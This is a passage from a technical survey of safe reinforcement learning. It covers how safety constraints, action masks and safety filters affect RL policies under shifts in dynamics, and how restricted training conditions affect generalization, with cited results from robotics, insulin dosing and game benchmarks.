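| Type 1 | None | 78.7 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Type 1 | Fixed rules | 73.2 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| Type 1 | Predictive | 85.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Type 2, pump | None | 80.1 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Type 2, pump | Fixed rules | 72.6 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 10.4 |
| Type 2, pump | Predictive | 93.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

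The rules made low-glucose events rarer, as intended. But they react to the current reading, while insulin and food act over hours. A forced dose overshoots and causes a low, the low triggers a snack, and the snack causes another high. The predictive filter avoids much of this because it accounts for insulin that is still working.

Fixed rules sometimes worked better than the predictive filter when the policy was very poor. The filter chooses among the doses that the policy already favors, so it can't help much when those doses are rarely good, as with PCPO. It also slowed evaluation runs from about 10 seconds to between 5 and 8 minutes for most algorithms, though this matters less for a decision every five minutes than it would for controlling a robot.

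In a short summary of the study, Kwon and colleagues conclude that "Safe RL needs test-time safety checks." Their results support such checks for policies trained on one patient. Another option is to prepare the policy for the change in advance.

### Making the limit cover a set of environments

A designer who expects conditions to vary can require the limit to hold in every environment in some set $\mathcal{U}$:

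$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J(\pi;P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi;P)\le d\;\text{ for every }P\in\mathcal{U}$$

where P is the dynamics of one possible environment. For the delivery robot, the set could contain every slip rate on the short route from 1% to 10%. To stay under its cap of 0.005 slips per trip even in the worst rain, the robot can take the short route on at most 5% of trips. It then earns no more than 8.09 per trip on a dry road, compared with 8.85 for the robot whose cap holds only there.

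A policy trained in varied conditions with a limit on its average cost can still exceed that limit in the harsher conditions. Suppose the robot trains half the time on dry days, with a 1% slip rate, and half the time in rain, with a 10% slip rate. An average cap of 0.005 slips per trip lets it take the short route on 9% of trips. In the rain it then slips about 0.009 times per trip, nearly twice the cap, but it slips so rarely on dry days that the average stays within the cap.

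*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) studies agents that learn in a controlled setting, where violations do no harm, and then move to the real world. Earlier guarantees for this kind of transfer assumed that everything relevant to safety works the same way in both places. Zubia and colleagues' method first makes the agent robust in the controlled setting and then guarantees safe transfer under a mild assumption, even if the safety-related dynamics differ. In their tests, the resulting policies stayed safe when those dynamics changed.

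### Why a single penalty can fail in the worst case

In a single environment, a constrained problem and its penalized version have the same best value, a property called *strong duality*. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody knew whether this is still true when the policy must stay within the limit even in the worst-case environment.

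Strong duality depends on being able to blend policies, for example by tossing a coin at the depot to choose between two plans for crossing a city. A robot that can't remember the toss can get the same average return and cost by tossing a new weighted coin at every junction, with the weights set by how often each plan would have brought it there. Policies without memory can therefore achieve every blend of return and cost.

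This trick fails when the robot doesn't know which environment it is in. Suppose only the first plan passes the river junction when all roads are open, but both plans pass it when one road is closed. To imitate the coin toss at the depot, the robot would have to follow the first plan at this junction every time if the roads are open, but only half the time if one is closed. It can't do both because it doesn't know whether a road is closed. Some blends of return and cost may then be impossible to achieve, which leaves gaps. If the best permitted policy lies in such a gap, there may be no penalty at which it scores highest. Training can then swing between a policy that breaks the limit and one that is more cautious than necessary.

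Zhang and colleagues restore strong duality by letting the agent choose one of several policies at random before each episode and keep it until the end. They prove that strong duality holds if some such mixture of policies satisfies the limits with a margin. Their calculation is conservative because it assumes that each policy in the mixture meets its own worst environment, although in reality all of them would meet the same one.

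Even with the right penalty λ, the worst-case problem is harder to solve than an ordinary one. In an ordinary problem, the learner can subtract λ times the cost from the reward and use the result to choose the best action in each state. In the worst-case problem, the environment that lowers return most may not be the one that causes the most harm. For the delivery robot, a landslide on the long route lowers return most, while rain causes the most slips. The learner has to track both worst cases, and the value of an action depends on the rest of the policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that methods that pick the best-looking action in each state don't work in general.

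They also found an exception, in which there is a probability β at every step that anything could happen, and the worst outcome is a failed state that earns nothing and meets none of the constraints. The worst case for return is then also the worst case for the constraints, and the problem reduces to an ordinary one with a discount factor of γ(1 − β) instead of γ. The agent protects itself against arbitrary disruption by giving less weight to the distant future. With γ at 0.99 and β at 0.05, the discount factor falls to 0.94, which shortens the agent's effective planning horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

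### From simulation to a real robot

Engineers who train robots in simulation often vary the simulated physics, but usually they limit only the average cost. *SPiDR* keeps this familiar setup and changes the cost. At each step, it asks several versions of the simulator to predict what happens next and adds a charge for disagreement:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

where v is the variance of the predicted next states, summed over all the quantities that describe the robot, and λ is now a fixed weight. For a four-legged robot, the predictions disagreed most at moments when it stumbled or flipped over. The charge steers the policy away from movements whose outcome the simulator can't predict well.

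The reasoning starts from a bound. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

$$\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\times(\text{average distance between simulated and real dynamics})$$

where $L_C$ measures how sharply future cost changes from one state to the next. With γ at 0.99, the fraction multiplies every modeling error by 99 times $L_C$, so small errors can require a large margin. If the added charge is at least as large as this error term and some policy can still meet the limit, the trained policy is safe in reality.

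On two real robots, policies trained this way stayed within their limits without any real-world training, and they performed as well as or better than policies from ordinary randomized training. However, the method detects errors only where the simulators' predictions differ, so it misses errors they share, such as those caused by a loose cable that none of them models. It can also make a robot avoid behavior that is safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

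*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses real data instead of a fixed set of simulators. Its algorithm learns a model of the robot's dynamics, samples several versions that fit the data so far, and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit in all of them. As data accumulate, the versions become more alike and the policy can operate closer to the limit. If the starting policy is already safe and there is a known bound on how wrong the first model can be, the algorithm guarantees with high probability that the robot stays within its limit throughout learning.

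The guarantee depends on drawing enough versions that at least one is close to the truth. With the same settings, the formula from Vignola and colleagues requires about 440 versions when one variable describes the robot and roughly 1.5 billion when there are four. They found that far fewer were enough in practice, and their experiments, including some on real hardware, were safe. But because those systems used fewer versions than the proof requires, the guarantee does not cover them.

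A different approach is to certify each policy before it is used, however it was trained. Dejavu, a method from *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, does this without running the new policy on the real system. It collects data from a policy already operating safely and reweights the data. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action, that step counts double. The weights multiply over an episode, so ten such steps give a weight of 1,024. From the reweighted costs, the method calculates an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost and approves the policy only if this bound is below the limit.

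A poor simulator doesn't weaken Dejavu's guarantee, but it can make approval take longer. The method also limits the total probability of ever approving an unsafe policy to some α, by allotting successive rounds of testing shares of α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, which never total more than α. The main drawback is that a policy that behaves very differently from the current one produces large weights, which make it hard to evaluate. The guarantee also assumes that the real environment stays the same, so a certificate earned in dry weather doesn't cover rain.

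### Policies and filters that adapt

A system can work out which environment it is in instead of preparing for every one at once. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two simulated robots with four tasks each. During training, five hidden properties, such as gravity, mass and friction, varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The test used values outside that range (0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5) and added more obstacles.

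The filter estimates the hidden physics from the robot's recent movements and predicts where each of several proposed actions would lead. It then subtracts a safety margin based on its recent errors, aiming to have errors exceed the margin only 2% of the time. If no action passes, it picks the one it predicts to be least dangerous. In the new conditions, combining this filter with a safety term in training gave the best balance of return and violations. CPO and another strict method, Saute, also kept violations low but had much lower returns. The other constrained methods varied widely. All of these competing methods received the true values of the hidden properties as input, so having this information was not enough to keep them both safe and effective.

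The accompanying theorem limits the average violation rate to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is how often the predictions miss by more than the margin and ε is how often no action passes the check. With δ at 2% and ε at 1%, the limit is about 3%. Even a filter with excellent predictions therefore can't protect a policy that often reaches situations where no action passes the check. The measured benefits were also uneven. In one set of runs on a button-pressing task, the base policy violated its constraint on 1.7% of steps, while the combined method did so on 1.6% to 2.4%, depending on how many actions the filter considered.

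*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on many constrained tasks and gives it a record of its past actions, rewards and costs, along with a cost budget. On unseen tasks with new arrangements of goals and obstacles, return rose and cost fell as the record grew, although the policy's network never changed. The agent took more risks when its budget was larger. The policy learns what is safe in a new task by acting there, so its first episodes, when the record is still short, are likely to be the riskiest.

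### What makes a limit carry over

A limit teaches a policy to avoid harm only in the conditions where it could have caused harm during training. CPO lost 10.6 points of time in range after training on one patient, but it kept violations low on robots with unfamiliar physics after training on a wide range of physics. The tasks are too different for a controlled comparison, but the results fit the idea that varied training helps a policy tell behavior that is generally safe from behavior that happened to be safe once.

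Variety in training helps only with changes that someone thought to include, or similar ones. A safety margin can also absorb small changes that nobody modeled, but it lowers return even on days when nothing has changed. A check at the time of use avoids most of that loss if its predictions hold up in the new conditions and a safe action is still available. A delivery robot that could measure how slippery the road is each morning would toss its coin on dry days and take the long route in the rain. It would earn 8.85 per trip on dry days and 8 in the rain, staying under its cap in both, whereas a robot that must use one policy in all weather can earn at most 8.09 on a dry day.

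## What happens when an action mask or safety filter is removed?

An action mask or safety filter can protect a policy in unfamiliar conditions, but it may not be available. A mask needs a list of possible actions, which a simulator can provide exactly but a real robot may not have. A safety filter may need more computing power or better sensors than the robot carries. The engineer then has to run the policy without that protection, and its behavior depends on what it learned while the mask or filter was blocking its mistakes.

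### Why a masked action keeps its score

Take Huang and Ontañón's example again, with four equally scored actions and a mask on the third. Suppose the policy tries the first action and gets a reward of 1. Training changes each score in proportion to the slope of the log-probability of the action the policy took:

$$\nabla\log\pi(a_1)=\left(1-\tfrac13,\,-\tfrac13,\,0,\,-\tfrac13\right)\approx(0.67,\,-0.33,\,0,\,-0.33)$$

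Without the mask, the update would be (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), and the third action would lose as much as the other untried ones.

If all four scores start at 1, a step of size 1 changes them to 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. This does no harm while the third action is masked. If the engineer then removes the mask, the policy picks the forbidden third action 23% of the time and the permitted second and fourth actions 16% each, although it has learned nothing about the third.

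Every action in this example earns the same reward, so over many tries the updates would cancel out. In a task with one good action and two equally bad ones, the updates would accumulate, raising the good action's score and lowering the bad ones'. The masked action's score would stay at its starting value, leaving it ranked second. In a deep network, that score can drift because all the actions share the network's earlier layers, but nothing in training directs the drift toward the correct value.

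### Harvesting with and without the mask

In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, the agent had 200 steps to harvest resources. At each step it had to select a map cell containing a unit it could command, and usually only two cells qualified, the ones containing its base and its worker. The mask blocked the other cells and invalid attack targets, but the agent still had to learn what to order and in which direction.

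The table compares agents that had the mask throughout, agents that lost it after training, and agents that never had it but were penalized for invalid actions. The figures are average returns over four training runs, and the penalty column shows the best of four penalty sizes.

| Map size | Mask in training and test | Mask in training only | Penalty, no mask | Invalid unit choices per episode after losing the mask |
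|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 40 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 0.5 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 1 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 0.5 | 150 |

Agents trained with an action mask kept between 43% and 84% of their return when it was removed. On the larger maps they wasted most of their turns on invalid actions, but about a quarter of their choices on the largest map were still valid, compared with 0.3% for random selection. So they had learned something about where their units were, even though they hadn't needed to while the mask was on.

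The drop on larger maps may be partly due to their greater number of masked cells. Suppose training raises the worker's cell to a score 5 points above every masked cell. Without the mask, the policy would choose the worker over a masked cell 91% of the time on the smallest map, which has 14 masked cells, but only 21% of the time on the largest, which has 574.

With a penalty of 0.01, the penalized agents almost never chose an invalid unit on any map, but they hardly harvested anything on the three larger maps. The agents that lost their mask, by contrast, had learned to harvest but had only partly learned to avoid invalid actions. On the smallest map, where rewards were easy to find, the best penalized agents learned both and did better than the agents that lost their mask.

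Huang and Ontañón also tried a hybrid, which blocks invalid actions but calculates each update as if there were no mask, so forbidden actions do lose score. Its return was at or near 40 on the three larger maps. But its updates changed the policy much more sharply, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% for ordinary masking. They didn't test this version with the mask removed, so we don't know whether its policy had learned the rule.

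### How training without a mask suppresses useful actions

Training without a mask, which avoids the trouble of removing one later, can also weaken a policy. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then descend. Descending is useless everywhere in the corridor, so training lowers its score there. The network uses many of the same internal features for the corridor and the staircase, so the score falls at the staircase too. By the time the agent first reaches the staircase, it may almost never try to descend.

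Zabounidis and colleagues proved a bound on this effect for policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features φ(s). Let a be an action that is invalid in every state visited so far, and s* an unvisited state where it is valid. If all n actions start out equally likely, then after T updates

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},\qquad K_T=\sum_{\tau<T}\eta\,\phi(s^*)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi_\tau(a|s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big]$$

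Here η is the step size, and A, the advantage, is how much better or worse an action does than the policy's average in that state. The bound needs two conditions:

1. In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one.
2. The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, so that each update lowering the action's score there also lowers it at s*.

With 43 actions, each starts at a probability of 2.3%. Once K reaches 5, the needed action has a probability of at most 0.016%.

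Zabounidis and colleagues' description of this as exponential decay over training is stronger than the formula supports. The bound is exponential in K, but each update adds to K in proportion to how often the policy still tries the action, so K grows more slowly as the action becomes rare.

An entropy bonus keeps an action's probability above zero, but the guaranteed minimum is only $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that minimum is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is too small to offer any protection in practice. A much larger $\beta$ would raise the minimum but also make the policy act more randomly everywhere.

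The experiments used Craftax, a survival game with nine floors and 43 actions. An agent can descend only when it stands on a ladder and has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without masks, the probability that the agent descended when it could fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and stayed under 1% for more than 100 million. With masks, this probability stayed between about 50% and 100%.

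The same thing may have happened to Huang and Ontañón's penalized agents. A cell becomes a valid choice when the worker moves into it, and by then the agent may have learned not to choose it.

Suppression seems to delay learning more than prevent it. After a billion frames, unmasked agents on Craftax scored only 4% to 12% less than masked ones, depending on the network. On a simpler version of the game, the gap was smaller, and with one network the unmasked agent scored slightly higher.

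### Teaching a policy which actions are valid

Masks prevent suppression by keeping invalid actions out of the update. But this also means the network gets no signal that would help it distinguish a staircase from a corridor. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's internal features in states where an action was valid and states where it wasn't. With masking alone, it stayed at about 0.8 or higher.

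They then also trained the network to predict which actions are valid in each state, using the true masks as labels. After training, the policy can use its own predictions as a mask. This cut the correlation to about 0.4. The table shows returns on Craftax for three kinds of network.

| Network | Never masked | Masks only, true masks at test | Masks only, no true masks at test | Masks and prediction, true masks at test | Masks and prediction, predicted masks at test |
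|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, with two kinds of memory | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Feedforward, no memory | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |

The collapse to −0.9 isn't directly comparable to the apparently much smaller losses in the harvesting game, because the two tests differ. Zabounidis and colleagues evaluated every agent with predicted masks, but the agent trained on masks alone had never learned to predict them. They attribute its collapse partly to this. The −0.9 therefore doesn't show how the agent would perform if its mask were simply switched off.

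With one network, the agent trained with masks scored 48.8 when it had true masks and 43.2 when it didn't, a drop of 11%. With the other two networks, the loss was 4% or less. The paper reports the 11% drop as 2% because it compares 43.2 with 43.9, the score of an agent that never had masks. If nobody can supply masks after training, the agent that never had them ends up about as good, although it learns more slowly.

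The mask predictions were 99% accurate. If that figure counts each action separately, then with 43 actions to judge, the agent still makes a mistake about once every two or three decisions. In training, the successful version gave more weight to errors that would change the policy's behavior, such as ruling out an action it was about to take. A version without this weighting scored 21.2 with predicted masks, less than half the successful version's score.

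### Policies that come to depend on a safety filter

Safety filters raise the same problem for continuous actions, such as how hard to steer. A policy trained with a filter may depend on it to correct dangerous actions it proposes. Adding a filter only after training may also make the policy work badly. The policy can keep pushing toward a limit while the filter pushes back, which produces jerky, inefficient movement known as *chattering*.

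*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested both cases on a small drone flying a figure eight. The path extended slightly beyond the area where the drone was allowed to fly, so following it perfectly would violate the constraints. The filter simulated 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change to the proposed motor thrusts that kept the drone safe. Training also penalized the policy by α times the squared size of each correction, and started every episode in a state from which the drone could stay safe.

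The table gives returns in simulation, averaged over five training runs. The maximum possible return is 250. The last column measures how abruptly the thrusts changed with the filter on, so higher values mean more chattering.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
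| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

The drone trained without a filter or penalty lost 10% of its return when the filter was turned on, and it chattered the most. Training with the filter and a light penalty gave the best result with the filter on, but that policy's return fell from 214 to 31 when the filter was removed. Raising the penalty weight to 10 eliminated this dependence on average and lowered the return by about 3 points, although results without the filter varied widely.

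Training with a simple penalty for violations and no filter gave most of the same benefit when the filter was turned on later. On a real drone, which always flew with the filter, the gap was even smaller, with 316 for the best filter-trained policy and 312 for one trained with a violation penalty. The clearest advantage of filtering was safety during training. In simulation, the filter-trained drones broke a limit on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with at least 67% for the others.

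### A car that never had to avoid obstacles

A return near zero shows that a policy has failed, but not whether it ever learned to avoid the danger. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) measured collisions directly in *ShieldNN*. They trained a simulated car to drive along a curved road with stationary pedestrians. Their filter corrected the steering whenever the car was heading for a pedestrian. One agent trained with the filter, another without it, and a third on an empty road.

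With the filter on during testing, the two agents trained among pedestrians hit none in 200 episodes, and the agent trained on an empty road hit one in 0.5% of episodes. With the filter off, the agent trained without it hit a pedestrian in 8.5% of episodes, the filter-trained agent in 44%, and the empty-road agent in 99.5%. When Ferlez and colleagues also moved the pedestrians by a meter or two, the rate rose to 34% for the agent trained without the filter and 60% for the filter-trained agent. The filter-trained agent had learned to avoid people somewhat, perhaps because the reward favored keeping a distance, but much less than the agent trained without the filter's corrections.

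The reward also included a penalty of 100 for each collision. With the filter preventing collisions, the filter-trained agent had only three in all of its training, so it hardly ever received the penalty that would have taught it to steer around people.

By the end of training, the agent trained with the filter also hit the curb more often, in 30% of episodes compared with 8% for the agent trained without it. The filter steered the car away from pedestrians but sometimes toward the edge of the road, a danger it didn't cover. In the 200 test episodes with the filter on, however, both agents completed the whole track. Ferlez and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind, so some of these differences could be luck.

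### Different proposals, same action

A filter that makes the smallest possible correction hides how far a proposed action exceeds the limit, as well as the collisions it prevents. Suppose a robot may move at up to 2 meters per second. Whether the policy proposes 3 or 30, the filter reduces the speed to 2. The robot does the same thing and gets the same reward, so training does not favor the milder proposal. If the filter is removed, the difference between 3 and 30 matters a great deal because the proposed speed is no longer reduced.

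Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They proved that all proposals along a line straight outward from the edge of the safe region have the same value as the safe action at the edge. Because the value is flat in that direction, an algorithm that improves the policy by following its slope gets no push back toward safety. A masked action in a discrete task has the same problem, since its score gets no update.

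Aliasing can hurt a policy even while the filter is on. In a worked example with a simulated quadrotor, the best action was safe, and an unfiltered learner found it in 50 updates. When the filter was treated as part of the environment, the learner kept proposing actions outside the safe region, and even the filter's corrected actions missed the best one.

This fits with the theorem by Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter doesn't lower the best achievable safe return, because the theorem covers the best policy's return, not whether a particular algorithm will find that policy.

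Some engineers instead make the filter the final layer of the policy network and pass the learning signal back through it. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the two designs have the same best value. For one common family of algorithms with random policies, the updates are also identical. For policies that always choose the same action, the built-in filter passes back no signal in the outward direction, and in their experiments aliasing did more damage in this design.

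The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for the correction, as in the drone experiments. If the penalty is w times the square of the correction's size, it is w for proposing 3 meters per second and 784w for proposing 30, so the policy again has a reason to move toward the safe region. With remedies of this kind, the built-in design matched or beat the other in a range of tasks. But the penalty also changes what the policy optimizes, which may be why the drone with the heaviest penalty earned less reward than the one with a weight of 1, even with the filter on.

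### Training with a filter in order to remove it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to train policies that could do without the filter. They wanted to run humanoid robots, which have little computing power to spare and only noisy estimates of their position. Their filter uses a *control barrier function* h, which is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge. In a navigation task, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the velocity v must satisfy

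$$\nabla h\cdot v\;\ge\;-\alpha h$$

where α is now a fixed rate. With α at 1 per second, a robot 2 meters from a wall may approach it at up to 2 meters per second, but at half a meter it must slow to half a meter per second. If a proposal breaks this rule, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies it. The policy also pays a penalty with two parts. One grows with how badly the proposal broke the rule, and the other with how much the filter changed it.

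Researchers compared four kinds of training on a simple task in which a point had to reach a goal without hitting anything. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter at test (%) | Success without filter at test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety penalty | – | 51.4 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Safety penalty only | – | 91.9 |
| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |

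After the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone performed worst, even worse than the one trained with no safety measures. The reason is probably the same as for the car: the ordinary reward included a penalty for collisions, but only the policies trained without a filter ever received it.

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the recovery. Adding the filter raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, the filter's benefit grew to about 4 points (91.7% compared with 87.6%). The filter helped more during training, which converged faster and avoided violations. An engineer who can tolerate crashes in a simulator may therefore get most of the benefit from the penalty alone.

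Policies trained with both the filter and the penalty then ran on a real humanoid without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with 30 cm high steps, where a policy trained with neither the filter nor the penalty tripped. Yang and colleagues didn't report robot results for policies trained with only the penalty or only the filter.

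A policy may also come to depend less on the filter without a special penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, a 2025 study of a drifting car, the filter made heavy corrections early in training and fewer later, as the policy's proposed actions became smoother. Episodes ended when the car strayed too far from its path, which may have helped the policy learn to plan better. But a policy that needs few corrections may still need them at the most dangerous moments, so only a test with the filter off can show whether the policy is safe without it.

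### Permanent rules and borrowed judgment

Some engineers avoid the problem by never removing the filter. *FAITH* (2026) trains the policy through a filter, with no safety term in the reward, and keeps the filter on afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it. In such systems, a policy that would be dangerous without the filter isn't necessarily weak, because nobody plans to run it alone.

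Masks for permanent rules are the easiest case. The harvesting game can always list the cells that contain units, so an agent doesn't need to learn to avoid empty cells as long as it plays that game.

A mask can also keep a policy from learning a judgment it will need once the mask is removed. Suppose a dispatcher checks the roads each morning and blocks a delivery robot's short route when it is icy. The robot could work for years without an accident and never learn to recognize ice. If the company then removes the dispatcher, the robot will have to judge whether the route is safe, which it has never practiced.

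The masks in Craftax mix the two. Most of them block actions that would do nothing, such as making a pickaxe without wood, so an agent that loses them mainly wastes turns. But some block steps into lava. In the simpler version of the game, touching lava ends the episode, and an agent that has always had the mask has never seen this happen.

A permanent rule can be applied after training only if the necessary information is still available. The rule for descending in Craftax never changes, but applying it requires knowing how many monsters the agent has killed and whether it is standing on a ladder. A simulator has this information, while a robot facing a similar rule might have to infer it from a camera. One option is to learn the mask. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates from experience which actions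 would change anything and blocks the rest. The agent can then keep using the mask after training, although it now depends on those estimates being right.

If a policy will have to act without its mask or filter, the experiments favor teaching it during training which actions to avoid, either by having it predict which actions are valid or by penalizing it when the filter corrects it. This restores most of the lost performance, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a filter can. Yang and colleagues' best policy still failed in 7% of layouts without its filter. All of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drones broke their limits when flown without a filter, even those trained with the heaviest penalty.

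## Do restricted training conditions help or hurt generalization?

Designers can restrict the conditions a policy trains in as well as its actions, for example by choosing the levels of a game, the terrain under a robot or the problems a language model trains on. Researchers use the word "curriculum" for at least three ways of doing this. Some train the policy in a narrow range of conditions from start to finish. Others start with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves, or let a program pick conditions that are currently hard for the policy.

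These practices should affect generalization differently. A policy trained only on a narrow range of conditions can rely on anything that stays constant within that range. If the delivery robot trains only on dry roads, it learns to take the short route every time, and in the rain it earns 7 per trip instead of 8. If it starts on dry roads and rain is added later, it should eventually learn the same policy as a robot that trained in both from the start, because both end up training on the same conditions. Starting narrow and widening the range may save time, but it changes the final policy only if it helps the robot find behavior it would otherwise miss or leaves it with habits it can't unlearn. Picking hard conditions changes how much each condition counts in training, so it can lead to a different policy however long training lasts.

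A curriculum that only speeds up learning can look as if it improves generalization when training stops before the slower policy has caught up.

### Training on a limited set of levels

The classic evidence on narrow training comes from games with computer-generated levels. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and tested them on new levels. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

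| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the larger network solved almost all of them but failed a third of the new ones. Its training score did not reveal the problem, since it was slightly higher than the score of the agent trained on unlimited levels. Every agent trained for the same 256 million steps, so the difference came from the variety of levels rather than the amount of training.

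Training on a limited set of levels can also lower scores on those same levels. In a harder version of the game with several coins per level, agents scored 14.0 on their training levels with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set works as a curriculum because agents learn skills on its easy levels that help them on the hard ones.

They also found that, for agents trained on only 500 CoinRun levels, a larger entropy bonus raised the score on new levels by more than standard techniques from other areas of machine learning, such as randomly switching off parts of the network. So in this game, a constraint on the policy's probabilities partly made up for the lack of varied training levels.

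*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, extended the test to 16 games, together called Procgen. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In a second experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and agents had to finish each one to reach the next. The agents became competent on the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

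Later studies found much the same. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis, reports that leading algorithms had significant gaps between training and test scores in all 16 games. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 levels are enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, while Procgen takes more than 10,000. The number needed depends on how much the levels vary, so it isn't surprising that policies trained on a single diabetes patient did worse on others.

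Agents trained on generated levels, even an unlimited number of them, see only what the generator can produce. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) tested such agents on levels designed by people and found that success depended heavily on how the generator worked.

### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

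The best-known example of widening the training range is OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019. OpenAI used *domain randomization*, which varies properties of the simulator, such as friction and the size of the cube, so that reality looks like one more variation. The automatic version starts each property at a single value and regularly tests the policy with one property at the edge of its current range. The range grows if the policy does well there and shrinks if it does badly. Policies trained this way worked much better on the real hand than policies trained with OpenAI's earlier, manually chosen ranges. But the automatic ranges also ended up wider, so this comparison doesn't show that starting narrow helped.

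In 2019, Farquhar and colleagues applied the same idea to actions and called it *growing action spaces*. In StarCraft battles with many units, their agent first gave one order to each large group of units, and later commanded smaller groups. It used what it had learned about the coarse orders as a starting point for the finer ones, and it learned better than an agent that had the finer orders from the beginning. But the researchers tested the agent on the same kind of battle they trained it on, so the result doesn't show whether the restriction helped it generalize.

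A recent robot benchmark comes closer to separating the two. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula. Eight numbers, including slope and stair height, describe each terrain, and shrinking them all toward flat ground makes it easier. The table shows how often the robots crossed without falling on seven kinds of terrain that none of the curricula included, such as staircases and trenches. Each figure is the average of five runs.

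| Training terrain | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difficulty throughout | 52.5 | 30.2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 9.9 |
| Easy throughout (10% of full difficulty) | 55.4 | 38.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 8.0 |
| Random mix of easy and hard throughout | 58.5 | 42.5 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 11.8 |
| Harder after each success | 58.9 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 42.8 | 11.9 |

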